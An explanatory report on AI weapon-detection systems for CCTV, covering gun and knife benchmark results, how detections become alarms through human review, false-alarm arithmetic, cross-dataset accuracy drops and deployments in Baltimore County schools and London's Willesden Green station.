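Researchers trained Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects pixel by pixel, on 500 close-up pictures in which they had labelled the hand and the knife separately. The network identified both with a confidence above 90%. Software can therefore separate a blade from the fingers around it in a sharp close-up, but this is much harder when the hand and knife are only a few dozen blurred pixels.

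### Guns and knives in recent tests

The table compares guns and knives within each study. Higher scores are better. All scores except ArmFormer's are AP at an IoU of 0.5, so they are only comparable within a row.

| Study | Model | Guns | Knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | YOLOv8 | 91.9 | 78.5 |
| City Sentinel | Two YOLOv8 detectors | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| ArmFormer, handguns only | ArmFormer | 82.2 | 80.8 |
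| HOD, easy images | YOLOv5 | 98.4 | 95.1 |
| HOD, hard images | YOLOv5 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| HOD, easy images | Faster R-CNN | 94.3 | 89.7 |
| HOD, hard images | Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 52.8 |

Mandal and colleagues attribute their high score for guns to the consistent shape of guns and to having enough training images. They took their gun and knife images from a public collection on Roboflow, a site for sharing labelled images, and do not say how many came from surveillance cameras. City Sentinel's result may reflect differences in how its two detectors were trained as much as differences between guns and knives.

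*ArmFormer* (Kambhatla, Islam and Ahmed, 2025) reports almost no gap between handguns and knives. Its model labels every pixel and is scored on how closely the pixels it labels as a weapon overlap the correct ones. Six of the seven other models tested on the same images also did better on handguns, by 1 to 11 points, while one did far better on knives. But the researchers chose high-quality pictures from Google Open Images and a database of guns in films, then removed background clutter. Removing the clutter takes away much of what makes a knife hard to see, since a thin blade can no longer blend into it.

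*HOD*, a 2024 benchmark by Ha, Kim and Na, sorts web images by difficulty. The hard ones include small weapons, weapons the same colour as the background, guns pointing at the camera and knives with only the handle showing. The models in the table were trained on both easy and hard images. Knives scored lower than guns in all four rows, even though the training set had about twice as many knife pictures as gun pictures. With Faster R-CNN, the gap grew from about 5 points on easy images to 12 on hard ones, but with YOLOv5 it shrank. The hard test set contained only 48 guns and 77 knives, so a difference of a point or two means little.

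When Ha and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on easy images alone, it scored higher on knives than on guns in the easy test (95.0 against 91.6) but much lower on knives in the hard test (49.7 against 61.5). Faster R-CNN showed the opposite pattern. The gap between knives and guns therefore depends on the detector and the images as well as the weapon.

Knives therefore usually score lower, by 1 to 13 points, but these tests are weak evidence about CCTV. Many other papers hide the difference by grouping guns and knives together. Dumitru and Spînu merged all weapons into one category and reported an AP of 94.7. *PDGV-DETR* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a headline mAP of 93.0 for guns and knives together, which could mean 93 for each or 99 for guns and 87 for knives. Site operators who are mainly worried about knives should ask for the knife score alone, measured on cameras like their own.

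### Tool or weapon

Standard tests count every correctly labelled knife as a success, whether a cook or an attacker is holding it. A detector in a school canteen could therefore have a precision of 100% and still send the office needless alerts throughout lunch. This is less of a problem with handguns because, in most schools, any visible handgun warrants an alert unless it belongs to a police officer or guard.

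Noever and Miller Noever suggest judging a knife by its location. In an elementary school, they would treat any knife outside the cafeteria as a threat. In a kitchen or workshop, they would treat a knife as a threat only if the person held it in certain ways, such as overhand for a downward stab. A site can apply the location rule by turning off knife alerts on its kitchen cameras, but then an attack in the kitchen won't trigger an alert either.

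Knowing the type of knife helps only a little in judging whether the person holding it is dangerous. KnifeHunter records whether each product could be an offensive weapon under UK law, which is useful to an officer who has seized a knife. But an attacker can use a bread knife, and a collector can own a combat knife for years without hurting anyone.

Grega and colleagues' detector could not distinguish an attacker from a victim, so it searched two areas around every person: where an attacker would hold a knife and where a victim would face one. They treated a knife as dangerous only when someone was holding it. This rule excludes a knife lying on a counter but still counts a cook holding one as dangerous, and they left it to the operator to judge whether there was a real threat.

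### Does posture reveal intent?

It would help if software could tell from a person's body whether they were about to attack. Noever and Miller Noever tried this with PoseNet, a program that locates joints in an image. They found that the joints gave less information than one might expect from a full view of the body. The wrist was the main useful point, and they used it to help distinguish a hand holding a knife from an empty fist. They report no accuracy for recognising intent.

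They also proposed, but did not test, a rule that uses the outlines of the hand and knife to flag a possible overhand strike when the hand is above the knife. This rule would flag someone carrying a knife point-down at their side, the usual safe way to carry one across a kitchen.

Other studies use posture to find weapons. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues combined posture with the hand's appearance to detect handguns. SCI2S describes a 2022 method that uses posture to locate the hands, adjusts the size of the search area for distance from the camera and then looks for a weapon there. The method was more robust than the alternatives in indoor and outdoor footage. Both studies measured weapon detection, so neither shows what the person meant to do.

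A single frame may not be enough to tell violence from harmless contact. Li and colleagues note that a friendly hug can look like a fight, and a high-five like a slap. They think posture, the positions of the people and the direction of the weapon could support a first guess, but that only a sequence of frames can confirm it. They limited their own detector to locating people and weapons.

Video reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. *Real Time Multi-Class Weapon and Physical Aggression Event Detection Using YOLO26* (2026) reports that earlier models for recognising violence in video still produced false positives on hugs and friendly gestures. Dumitru and Spînu trained a video network to sort clips into normal behaviour, fights and vandalism, with 94.3% accuracy on validation clips. The network recognises fights rather than predicting them, so an alert comes after the violence has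 begun.

Testing whether posture reveals intent would require comparing footage of people shortly before a knife attack with footage of people holding similar knives for ordinary reasons in similar places. None of these studies did this. Actors could stage the footage, but a detector trained on it might learn how actors play an attacker. There may also be little to detect until the last moment, because most knife attacks are not planned, according to Miroslaw Bober, the Surrey professor who led the work on the police knife-recognition software.

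## How detections become alarms

A detector produces a list of boxes with confidence scores, and many of the boxes are wrong. Vendors therefore add several checks before anyone calls the police. The checks usually follow the order below, though sites differ.

| Step | What happens | Who or what can stop the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The software discards boxes with low scores | The software, at a setting chosen in advance |
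| Several frames | The software waits to see whether the detection persists | The software |
| Human review | A person looks at the flagged image, sometimes with a short clip | The reviewer, who may work for the vendor or the site |
| Notice to the site | Security staff and managers receive the image and its location | Staff with authority to cancel |
| Call to the police | A dispatcher sends officers | In practice, only the police |

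### Who can cancel an alert

ZeroEyes and Omnilert, two American vendors, arrange the human steps differently. At ZeroEyes, military and police veterans review flagged images around the clock at the company's own operations centre. If they judge the threat valid, they alert the police and the site's security team, which ZeroEyes (2026) says can happen within 3 to 5 seconds of detection. The site gets the alert at about the same time as the police, so it has little chance to stop the first call. ZeroEyes (2026) described the same procedure for knives when it added knife detection.

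In schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, people review Omnilert's alerts in two rounds. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's monitoring staff check every alert above a set threshold and pass on those they can't dismiss. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained staff in the district's safety department then validate or cancel the alert. They call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the same notifications, but only "for awareness purposes".

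The safety department officially decides how to respond, but anyone who receives the image can call the police. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received one alert from Kenwood High School in October 2025, 10 of them in the police department. Cancellations go out as separate messages, and Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that a user who enlarges the picture on a phone may overlook the cancellation. At Kenwood, police responded to an alert that the reviewers had already cancelled.

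WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. A cancellation is only useful if it reaches the person about to act on the alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page about the students' lawsuit over Kenwood, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. Both steps seem sensible however the lawsuit ends.

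Some sites may have no second round of review, which makes the vendor's reviewer the last person who can stop an alert. Omnilert advertises that its monitoring staff can verify a gun in as little as three seconds and that its system can start a response two seconds later. That response can include dispatching police, locking doors and sounding alarms.

### Confirmation over several frames

Before any person looks, the software can check its own detection by waiting to see whether it persists. The 2017 handgun alarm from Granada required five detections in a row. Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2021), in *MULTICAST*, extended the idea with three networks that work in sequence. The system keeps a "confirmation level" from 0 to 3 for each suspected gun:

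1. Faster R-CNN searches the whole frame for handguns, with a threshold of only 0.1. A detection sets the level to 1.
2. The software cuts out the area around the box, with some margin, and passes it to a second detector, EfficientDet, which has a threshold of 0.3. If EfficientDet also finds a handgun, the level rises to 2. If it does so in five consecutive frames, the level rises to 3 and the system raises an alarm.
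3. A third network takes the positions of the box in the last five frames and predicts its position in the next. If Faster R-CNN finds the gun there, the level stays at 3. If it doesn't, EfficientDet searches the predicted area for up to five frames, and the level drops to 0 if it finds nothing.

The third network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type designed for sequences. It processes only the coordinates of the boxes.

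The low thresholds are deliberate. As in the shoplifting system, the first stage is permissive and the second removes its mistakes. The third stage can recover a gun that the system loses when a hand turns or something briefly blocks the view. But it starts only after the second stage has confirmed a gun, so it cannot help with guns that the earlier stages missed.

To test the system as an alarm, the researchers recorded ten short videos with two home security cameras. Five showed a handgun, and five showed situations likely to cause a false alarm. They also tried a version that used the SSD detector instead of EfficientDet.

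| System | Alarms in 5 videos with a gun | Alarms in 5 videos without a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN alone | 5 | 4 |
| MULTICAST with SSD | 4 | 1 |
| MULTICAST with EfficientDet | 4 | 0 |

The paper's main claim is that MULTICAST reduces false alarms by 80%. That figure is the drop in the share of gun-free videos with false alarms, from 80% (four of five videos) to 0%. Five videos are too few to establish much. A system that raised a false alarm in 30% of such videos would still have about a one-in-six chance of raising none in five. In exchange for fewer false alarms, both versions of MULTICAST missed a gun that Faster R-CNN found.

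The comparison was also uneven. Faster R-CNN raised an alarm after a detection in one frame, while MULTICAST needed five. Olmos and colleagues did not test Faster R-CNN with a plain five-frame rule, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the difference came from the second detector and how much from waiting for five frames.

A larger test, on five YouTube clips scored frame by frame, showed a smaller effect. Overall, false positives fell by about 30%, from 648 to 457, while recall rose from 75% to 83%. In a clip of a real jewellery robbery, MULTICAST still found only 26 of the 135 visible guns. The SSD version had fewer false positives on these clips, 382, even though it was the version that raised a false alarm in the other test.

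### Five nearly identical frames

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of gun-free frames, and an alarm requires detections in five frames in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging all five would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion.

But consecutive frames are almost the same picture. At 15 frames per second, a rate that Omnilert gives for its software, the first and fifth frames are about a quarter of a second apart. A hand holding a phone hardly moves in that time, so whatever misled the detector in the first frame is usually still there in the fifth. Suppose that after one wrong frame there is a 90% chance that the next is wrong too. The chance of five in a row is then:

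0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066, or about one in 150

With these invented but plausible numbers, about two thirds of the errors last long enough to raise an alarm, and the five-frame rule removes the rest.

Olmos and colleagues found two kinds of false positive in their clips. Intermittent ones flicker as the score changes from frame to frame, and a rule that requires a detection to persist usually removes them. Persistent ones stay on a particular object, such as a drinking glass or a mobile phone, and the rule doesn't remove them because the detector keeps making the same mistake.

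In the paper's examples, the second detector rejected both the glass and the phone, which is the best argument for using two different networks. However, the researchers trained both on the same pistol pictures, so the two networks probably make some of the same mistakes.

Omnilert claims that its high frame rate gives "3-5X more opportunities to detect a gun every second" than rival products. The extra frames help if a gun is visible for only a fraction of a second, but if the gun is too dark or too far away in one frame, the next few frames will rarely be any better.

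Frames spaced further apart would provide stronger evidence, because the hand, the angle and the light have time to change. But they would also delay the alarm. Five frames half a second apart take two seconds to collect, and a gun may not stay in view that long.

### One false flag in a million frames

Even a tiny error rate produces many false flags when the software examines enough frames. Baltimore County says its system uses more than 7,000 cameras. The following example uses that number, but the rest is hypothetical and was not measured from Omnilert or any other product.

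Suppose the software reads each of 7,000 cameras once a second for ten hours a day:

7,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 252 million frames a day

If the software checks 252 million frames a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it produces 252 false flags a day, or 45,360 over 180 school days. Suppose one real gun appears in that time and the software flags it once. Only about one flag in 45,000 is then real, a precision of about 0.002%, even though the software is right on 99.9999% of gun-free frames. For half of the flags to be real, it could make only one mistake in about 45 billion frames.

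The example counts every wrongly flagged frame separately. In practice, a phone that the software flags for 20 seconds would probably lead to one alert instead of 20, so there would be fewer incidents. But real systems may analyze far more than one frame a second. At 15 frames a second, the same cameras would supply nearly 3.8 billion frames a day. The inspector general also counted 9,500 cameras in the district, not 7,000.

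The inspector general's other findings suggest that the illustration is roughly the right size. The Baltimore Banner reports that district staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and according to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and the 96% holds for the whole period, the software raised at least 50,000 flags in about two years.

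Ordinary tests are much too short to measure error rates this low. The stricter version of Grega and colleagues' pistol detector made no mistakes on 7,920 gun-free frames. By a standard statistical rule, its true error rate could still be as high as about one frame in 2,600, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 7,000 cameras would produce some 95,000 false flags a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million gun-free frames without an error, and more if many of the frames are near copies of each other.

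### What human review repairs

Human review makes these systems usable. Of every 10,000 objects the software flagged in Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring service removed about 9,600 and passed about 400 to the schools. Fewer than 4 of those required a call to the police. In the example above, the same filtering would reduce 252 false flags a day to about 10. The district allocated $560,000 a year for the service.

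Matthews notes that some of the alerts that didn't require the police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were false alarms. KTNV reports that ZeroEyes counted about 4,000 alerts to clients in 2026, and that more than 160 of them (about 4%) led police to apprehend someone, though not necessarily to arrest them. The rest may include toy guns, people who had left before the police arrived and mistakes, but ZeroEyes' count doesn't separate these either.

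A reviewer can usually reject a phone or an umbrella, but a convincing replica is much harder to reject. In January 2026, ZeroEyes announced more than 1,000 "confirmed gun detections" since 2023. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, a company spokesperson describes more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". If the two figures refer to the same detections, "confirmed" means that a reviewer thought the object looked like a gun, since a reviewer can tell little more from a still image.

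Reviewers can also trust alerts too much or too little. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warns that people tend to trust an automated alert even when the evidence contradicts it. In the students' complaint, the committee alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error at Kenwood and forwarded the alert. Grega and colleagues worried that people who see too many false alarms start to ignore them.

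Wrongly rejecting a real gun is the more dangerous mistake and the harder one to measure. If one flag in 45,000 is real, a reviewer who rejects every image without looking is right 99.998% of the time. The 96% that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out is good evidence that review reduces the schools' workload, but it doesn't show that reviewers would recognise a real gun.

### What reviewers never see

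Human review starts only after the software flags something. The ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the screens in the operations centre stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun, and that the team sees no live feed from any camera. This protects privacy, as the company says, but it also means that nobody in the operations centre can notice a gun that the software misses.

Like a vision-language model placed after a detector, reviewers can only reject what the software flags. Even if they made no mistakes, the share of visible guns that lead to an alert could not exceed the software's recall.

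Operators in a traditional control room can notice a gun crime by chance, as some British operators did while watching for something else. A reviewer whose screen stays blank until the software flags something cannot. A site can keep this protection by keeping its own operators as well, but loses it if it replaces them with the software.

Vendors' descriptions of human review are consistent with this limit. Omnilert describes human verification on its website as designed to "reduce false alerts", according to a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*. Human verification could not have helped at Antioch, because the software raised no alert for reviewers to check. Omnilert told Undark that the attacker did not brandish the gun in view of any camera running its software.

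A disguised weapon can fail to raise an alert even in full view of the camera. If the software gives the object a low score or labels it as something harmless, it sends no image to a reviewer, so nobody sees the scene. A person watching might have noticed how the carrier gripped the object, or that other people were backing away. If the software does flag the object, the reviewer sees the same disguise in a small, blurred picture and may well cancel the alert.

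A lower threshold would send more doubtful objects to human reviewers, who have to check each one. If each check takes 10 seconds, the 252 false flags in the illustration take 42 minutes a day. If a lower threshold produced a hundred times as many, checking them would take 70 hours a day, or about nine people working eight-hour shifts. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how many reviewers the vendor or the site is willing to pay for.

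## How accurate detectors are on test images

Reviewers only see what the detector flags, so the detector's recall limits the whole system. Published scores are often high, but many come from test images that closely resemble the training images, and detectors do much worse when the cameras and scenes are new. The 2025 review *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance* reports mAPs from about 70 to 99 for the studies it covers, and *City Sentinel* reports 85 to 93 for earlier YOLO systems on specially built weapon datasets.

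### What the published range includes

Some of the review's extreme values have little to do with guns on CCTV. Its highest precision, 99.5%, matches the result of a program that finds bullet holes in shooting-range targets. The review also covers X-ray and millimetre-wave scanners, which produce a different kind of image.

The lowest mAP matches that of a YOLO detector trained and tested on film stills, which scored 70.72. The same detector had an accuracy of 96.26%, so its developers could have quoted either figure. The review reports an impossible precision, "above 199%", so its figures are worth checking against the original studies.

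A single accuracy score can leave out how a detector performs under different conditions. One group of video studies mostly ignored occlusion (when something covers part of the weapon) and changes in lighting. One detector was 99% accurate when the gun stood out from the background but 64% accurate when the contrast was low. One team tested its system in a local police department but published no clear performance figures.

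### Tests that resemble the training data

Researchers usually train a detector on most of a set of images and test it on the rest. This works badly with video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Suppose a team randomly assigns 90% of a video's frames to the training set. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the detector has trained on a near copy of about 99% of the test frames.

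Splitting the data by video removes the near copies, but the test and training videos may still share a room or a camera. Film stills have a similar problem, since two from the same scene share an actor, a prop gun and the lighting. Many gun datasets draw on the Internet Movie Firearms Database, a website that catalogues guns in films, television and video games. According to *CCTV-Gun*, the site supplied most of the pictures in one collection of 51,000.

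Dumitru and Spînu held back 2,191 images for their final test, 444 of them without a weapon. The detector's AP of 94.3 was almost the same as its score on the validation images, which they take as evidence of "good generalization". This is good evidence that the detector had not simply memorised its training images, but the test images came from the same two public collections, so the result doesn't measure how well the detector would work on a new camera.

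A cross-dataset test uses images from cameras and scenes that were not in the training data. Scores can fall sharply on these tests, as they did when Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues tried their posture-based system on unfamiliar CCTV footage.

### Staged guns and real crimes

*CCTV-Gun* is the most informative comparison of staged and real footage among these studies, although its detectors date from 2023 or earlier. Its researchers took images from three existing datasets and labelled the handguns and the people in them:

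| Source | Footage | Images | With a handgun | Frame size | Average handgun size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash Gun Dataset (MGD) | Staged, 41 backgrounds | 2,857 | 2,852 | 512 × 512 | 25 pixels |
| US Real-time Gun Detection (USRT) | Staged, 3 cameras | 3,294 | 1,115 | 1920 × 1080 | 47 pixels |
| UCF-Crime (UCF) | Real robberies and shootings, 76 backgrounds | 1,616 | 1,597 | 320 × 240 | 16 pixels |

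The real footage comes from 57 robbery videos and 17 shooting videos, sampled at two frames per second. Its handguns are the smallest in pixels, but those in USRT are the smallest relative to the frame. If a detector shrinks a USRT frame to 640 pixels wide, the average handgun is also about 16 pixels in size.

The team trained five two-stage detectors, all starting with weights from COCO. Three were versions of Faster R-CNN with different feature-extraction networks: ResNet-50, an older convolutional network; ConvNeXt-T, a newer one; and Swin-T, a transformer, which relates different parts of an image to one another. The other two were DetectoRS, which feeds its later results back into earlier layers for a second pass, and Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer to predict the boxes.

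In the table, "own" means the researchers trained and tested the detector on separate images from the same source. "Other" means they trained it on the other two sources. The scores are AP for handguns at an IoU of 0.5.

| Detector | MGD, own | MGD, other | USRT, own | USRT, other | UCF, own | UCF, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 22.1 | 43.4 | 3.7 |
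| Deformable DETR | 89.3 | 61.2 | 36.5 | 15.9 | 48.4 | 11.7 |
| DetectoRS | 87.4 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 25.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 91.7 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 26.2 | 57.4 | 6.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 88.2 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 7.7 |

The detectors scored 43 to 57 on real crime footage when trained on other frames of real crime, but 4 to 12 when trained only on staged footage. A detector trained on actors and installed in a school or station is closer to the staged-only case, unless the vendor also trains it on footage from the site.

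The "own" test used 185 UCF images, while the "other" test used all 1,616. A cleaner comparison would score both versions of each detector on the same 185 images. The difference in test sets probably can't explain the whole fall in the average from 52 to 8, but it may explain some of it.

The 43 to 57 may also be too high. The researchers don't say whether they kept frames from the same video together when they divided the data into training and test sets. With about 22 frames per video, a random split would have put frames from nearly every robbery in both sets. In that case, the higher score partly reflects training on the same robberies, and a detector trained on real footage would do worse on a robbery that wasn't in its training data.

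Differences in labelling can also lower a cross-dataset score. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026), a paper on object detectors in general, warns that such tests mix real differences in appearance with side effects of how researchers labelled and scored the images. A sideways error of 6 pixels on a gun 16 pixels wide is enough to fail the IoU requirement, so a detector could lose points on UCF because another team's labels taught it to draw slightly different boxes.

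But after training on the staged sources, the detectors were also much worse at finding people in the real footage. Their AP for people there was 16 to 64, compared with 87 to 90 after training on UCF. On the two staged sources, they found people almost equally well whichever footage they had trained on. People are much larger than guns, and COCO contains many pictures of them. This suggests that the poor picture quality of the real footage caused much of the loss. Shrinking and degrading the staged training images might help, but the benchmark did not test this.

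Adding staged guns to the training did not help much either. The researchers trained five detectors on MGD and USRT, then on real crime footage from UCF. Four of them scored 4 to 11 points lower on UCF than detectors that went straight from COCO to UCF, and the fifth scored the same. When MGD was the target, training first on the other gun datasets raised four of the five scores, but by little more than a point at most.

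The benchmark provides almost no information about false alarms on real footage, because only 19 of the 1,616 UCF images have no handgun. The researchers chose frames in which they could see one. This also makes the test easier in one respect, because it leaves out moments when the gun was in view but too blurred for a person to recognise. USRT is the only source with many gun-free images. The researchers think these images contributed to the detectors' low scores on USRT, along with its knives, torches and long guns, which count as background.

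### Hands, blur and similar objects

*CCTV-Gun* also gives separate scores for images with three common difficulties. Each changes what the detector has to work with.

The hand holding a pistol usually covers the grip and trigger guard, the parts that give the gun its shape. Often only the barrel is visible, and at this resolution it is a narrow rectangle that is easily mistaken for other objects.

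If a gun moves while the camera is exposing a frame, its edges blur in the direction of movement. A 16-pixel gun that moves 8 pixels during the exposure spreads over 24 pixels, and its colour mixes with the background.

A phone in the scene may lower a detector's precision, even though it doesn't alter the image of the gun. The phone is another small, dark object, and the detector may give it a higher confidence score than the real weapon.

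The table gives the range of AP across the five detectors, each trained on footage from the same source.

| Difficulty | Source | Images | AP on all test images | AP on these images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | UCF | 34 | 43–57 | 21–44 |
| Occlusion | USRT | 17 | 37–49 | 16–63 |
| Blur | MGD | 17 | 87–92 | 76–78 |
| Blur | USRT | 33 | 37–49 | 23–43 |
| Similar objects | MGD | 29 | 87–92 | 68–74 |
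| Similar objects | USRT | 109 | 37–49 | 22–50 |

On the clear MGD images, blur lowered every detector's score by at least 10 points, and similar objects lowered it by at least 17. On USRT, similar objects made little difference to most detectors' scores, probably because they are so common in that test set that the overall score already reflects them.

The figures for occlusion don't support the researchers' conclusion that the models with the best overall scores also handle these difficulties best. Swin-T had the highest score on real crime footage, 57.4, but scored only 23.3 on the occluded images. ConvNeXt-T had almost the same overall score, 56.7, and scored 44.1 on the occluded images. There were only 34 occluded images, so a few frames from one robbery could produce this difference, and the scores are too unreliable for choosing a detector.

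### Distorting images on purpose

Real footage is often dark, blurred and noisy at once, so it is hard to tell which problem made a detector miss a weapon. Corral-Sanz et al. (2024), in *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, separated these causes by distorting ordinary pictures of guns in one way at a time. They trained a medium-sized YOLOv5 model on clean images only, with handgun pictures from the Granada collection and long-gun pictures from Google Images and stock photo sites.

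The test set had 892 images with 1,024 guns. Precision was 95.5% and recall was 83% on the clean versions at a threshold of 0.5. Recall was 92% for long guns but only 74% for handguns, which were smaller and more varied.

| Distortion | Strength | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83% |
| Random black and white pixels | 1%, 2%, 5% of the image | 56%, 39%, 15% |
| Darkening | γ = 1.5, 3, 5 | 81%, 72%, 56% |
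| Black squares | Three of 10%, two of 15%, one of 30% of the image | 80%, 76%, 72% |
| Blur | Filter 3, 9, 13 pixels wide | 81%, 77%, 77% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | Three smooth methods | 73–76% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | Blocky method | 47% |

The random pixels, known as salt-and-pepper noise, reduced detection by far the most. With 5% of pixels corrupted, the detector found only 5% of the handguns, although a person can usually still recognise an object through that much noise. One likely reason is that the network's first layers detect edges using very small patches. If 5% of pixels are wrong, about 37% of 3-by-3 patches (1 − 0.95⁹) contain at least one wrong pixel.

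This is also the least realistic distortion. Cameras in poor light produce a finer grain, and video compression smooths some of it away, so few recordings would have thousands of isolated black and white dots. A developer could also train the detector on noisy pictures. The result is useful as a warning that a detector can fail on a change that hardly troubles a person, but less useful as an estimate of recall on a night camera.

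Darkened images are closer to conditions in a car park at night. The researchers expressed each pixel's brightness I on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and replaced it with I^γ. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.125 when γ is 3, and 0.03 when γ is 5, which is almost black. Recall fell slightly at the mildest setting and by about a third at the darkest.

To imitate distance in the resolution test, the researchers reduced each image to a quarter of its pixels and enlarged it again by four methods. Recall was 47% with the method that repeats pixels and at least 73% with the methods that blend them. Since all four versions came from the same reduced image, the hard-edged blocks created by repeating pixels apparently did more harm than the loss of detail. A recorder or video player that enlarges pictures this way could therefore reduce recall without any change to the camera or the detector.

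Blur had the smallest effect, which seems to contradict *CCTV-Gun*. The size of the guns probably explains the difference. A filter a few pixels wide barely changes a gun that fills much of a stock photo, but it would erase most of a 16-pixel pistol. Corral-Sanz et al. also used an even blur, whereas a moving hand smears the image in one direction. They plan to test motion blur and combinations of distortions in later work.

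Most of the distortions made the detector miss guns without adding many false positives. Precision stayed between 88% and 95% in every test except the one with black squares, where it fell to between 76% and 81%. This kind of failure is hard to notice on a real site because a camera whose picture slowly gets darker or noisier produces fewer alerts, which staff may take to mean that there are fewer weapons.

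The same study includes a cross-dataset test on 100 images from the Localization of Firearm Carriers dataset. Recall on the undistorted images was 57%, compared with 83% on the original test set. Recall for long guns fell from 92% to 38%, while recall for handguns hardly changed. The researchers attribute this drop to the new images' darker backgrounds. The long guns in the training set also came largely from stock photos, so the 92% may have reflected how easy those pictures were. The new test had only 50 long guns, but the drop is too large to be due to sampling chance.

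### Newer detectors and vision-language models

*CCTV-Gun* tested an older generation of detectors, and current ones may do better. It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed, because none of the later studies below trains a newer detector on staged footage and reports its AP on the same real crime frames.

Das and colleagues trained YOLOv11 on still pictures of guns and tested it on staged video from a different collection, where its AP was 81. This cross-dataset result is encouraging. Older detectors scored only 48 to 61 on unfamiliar MGD images, though the two tests used different footage. The staged video is sharp, at 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the researchers give no AP for real crime footage.

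Nine versions of a clip classifier were 93% to 100% accurate on staged clips and 66% to 92% accurate on clips of real crimes. One version's accuracy fell from 100% to 76%. The classifiers had also trained on clips from the real collection, so the whole difference can't be due to unfamiliar footage, and real crime footage is harder to classify.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether vision-language models avoid the problem. They might, because they learn from far more varied pictures than any weapon dataset contains. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) tested several such models on surveillance video without training them for the task. They detected violence well in one collection but did worse in a second.

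Cavasin and colleagues asked four models about the crimes in UCF-Crime, the collection that supplied the real footage for the gun benchmark. They also checked 5,909 frames by hand to see whether the crime was recognisable in each. The last column of the table gives results for the 50 shooting videos, averaged over three wordings of the question.

| Model | Recognisable crime frames flagged | Other frames wrongly flagged | Shooting videos with at least one flag |
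|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 71% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 97% |

All four models flagged a smaller share of videos for shootings than for any of the other 12 types of crime. InstructBLIP's 97% is weak evidence of accuracy, because the model answered "yes" to most frames regardless of content. The models received only one frame per second, so they may have missed the shots, which last only a moment. They were also asked whether the frame showed a shooting, so a model that detected a man with a pistol at his side could correctly answer "no". Asking directly about guns might produce better results.

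Qwen2.5-VL produced the fewest false positives. On 50 videos of normal activity, it flagged an average of about 0.07% of frames per question. At one frame per second, that rate would still produce about 25 flags per camera in ten hours.

These are small models with about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Princeton Engineering describes a test of 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on public footage from American police departments. The models had to recognise events such as an officer running, handcuffing someone or drawing a weapon. The best were right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips, and the worst 11%. Developers have since released much stronger models, but many events in the test are easier to see than a small gun on a distant camera.

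## What has happened in schools and stations

Staff at a school or station can count a detection system's alerts but not its misses, because, unlike researchers using a test set, they don't know how many weapons pass the cameras. Evidence about systems in use therefore comes mostly from operators' and vendors' alert totals, and from a few incidents that went badly enough for journalists or officials to investigate.

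### Willesden Green

From October 2022 to September 2023, the London Underground used software to analyse pictures from about 24 cameras at Willesden Green station and alert staff to unusual events. *Smart Stations* is the internal review of the trial by Transport for London (TfL), which operates the network. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* (2024) repeats a *Wired* report that TfL tested 11 algorithms. TfL itself lists 11 "use cases", such as fare evasion, unattended items, and crime and anti-social behaviour. These cover about 30 kinds of event, including a person carrying or using a weapon.

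The software raised more than 44,000 alerts. More than half were for fare evasion, and TfL logged these without notifying station staff. About 19,000 alerts went to the station's supervisors, an average of 55 a day.

To prepare the weapon alerts, a firearms officer from the British Transport Police carried a machete and a handgun around the station outside opening hours. TfL was pleased with the results, given the quality of the pictures, which came from analogue cameras about 20 years old. TfL does not report how often the officer showed a weapon or how often the software detected it, so recall cannot be calculated. TfL also used such simulations to train its models. If the weapon model was trained on footage of the same officer and weapons from the same cameras, the tests were easier than a real incident would be.

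TfL writes in its review that there were "no reported alerts or reported incidents for weapons", but the review's breakdown of crime alerts lists six for weapons. A reader of the released documents made the six public in the forum thread *AI CCTV analysis at Willesden Green*, calling them "real" alerts but adding that they may have been false positives.

The four figures in TfL's breakdown add up to its stated total of 720 only if the six alerts are included, so the number has been read correctly. The six most likely came from the officer's tests, since TfL notes that its totals include alerts from simulations. "No reported alerts" could then refer to normal operation. But TfL doesn't say where the six came from, so some may have been false alarms.

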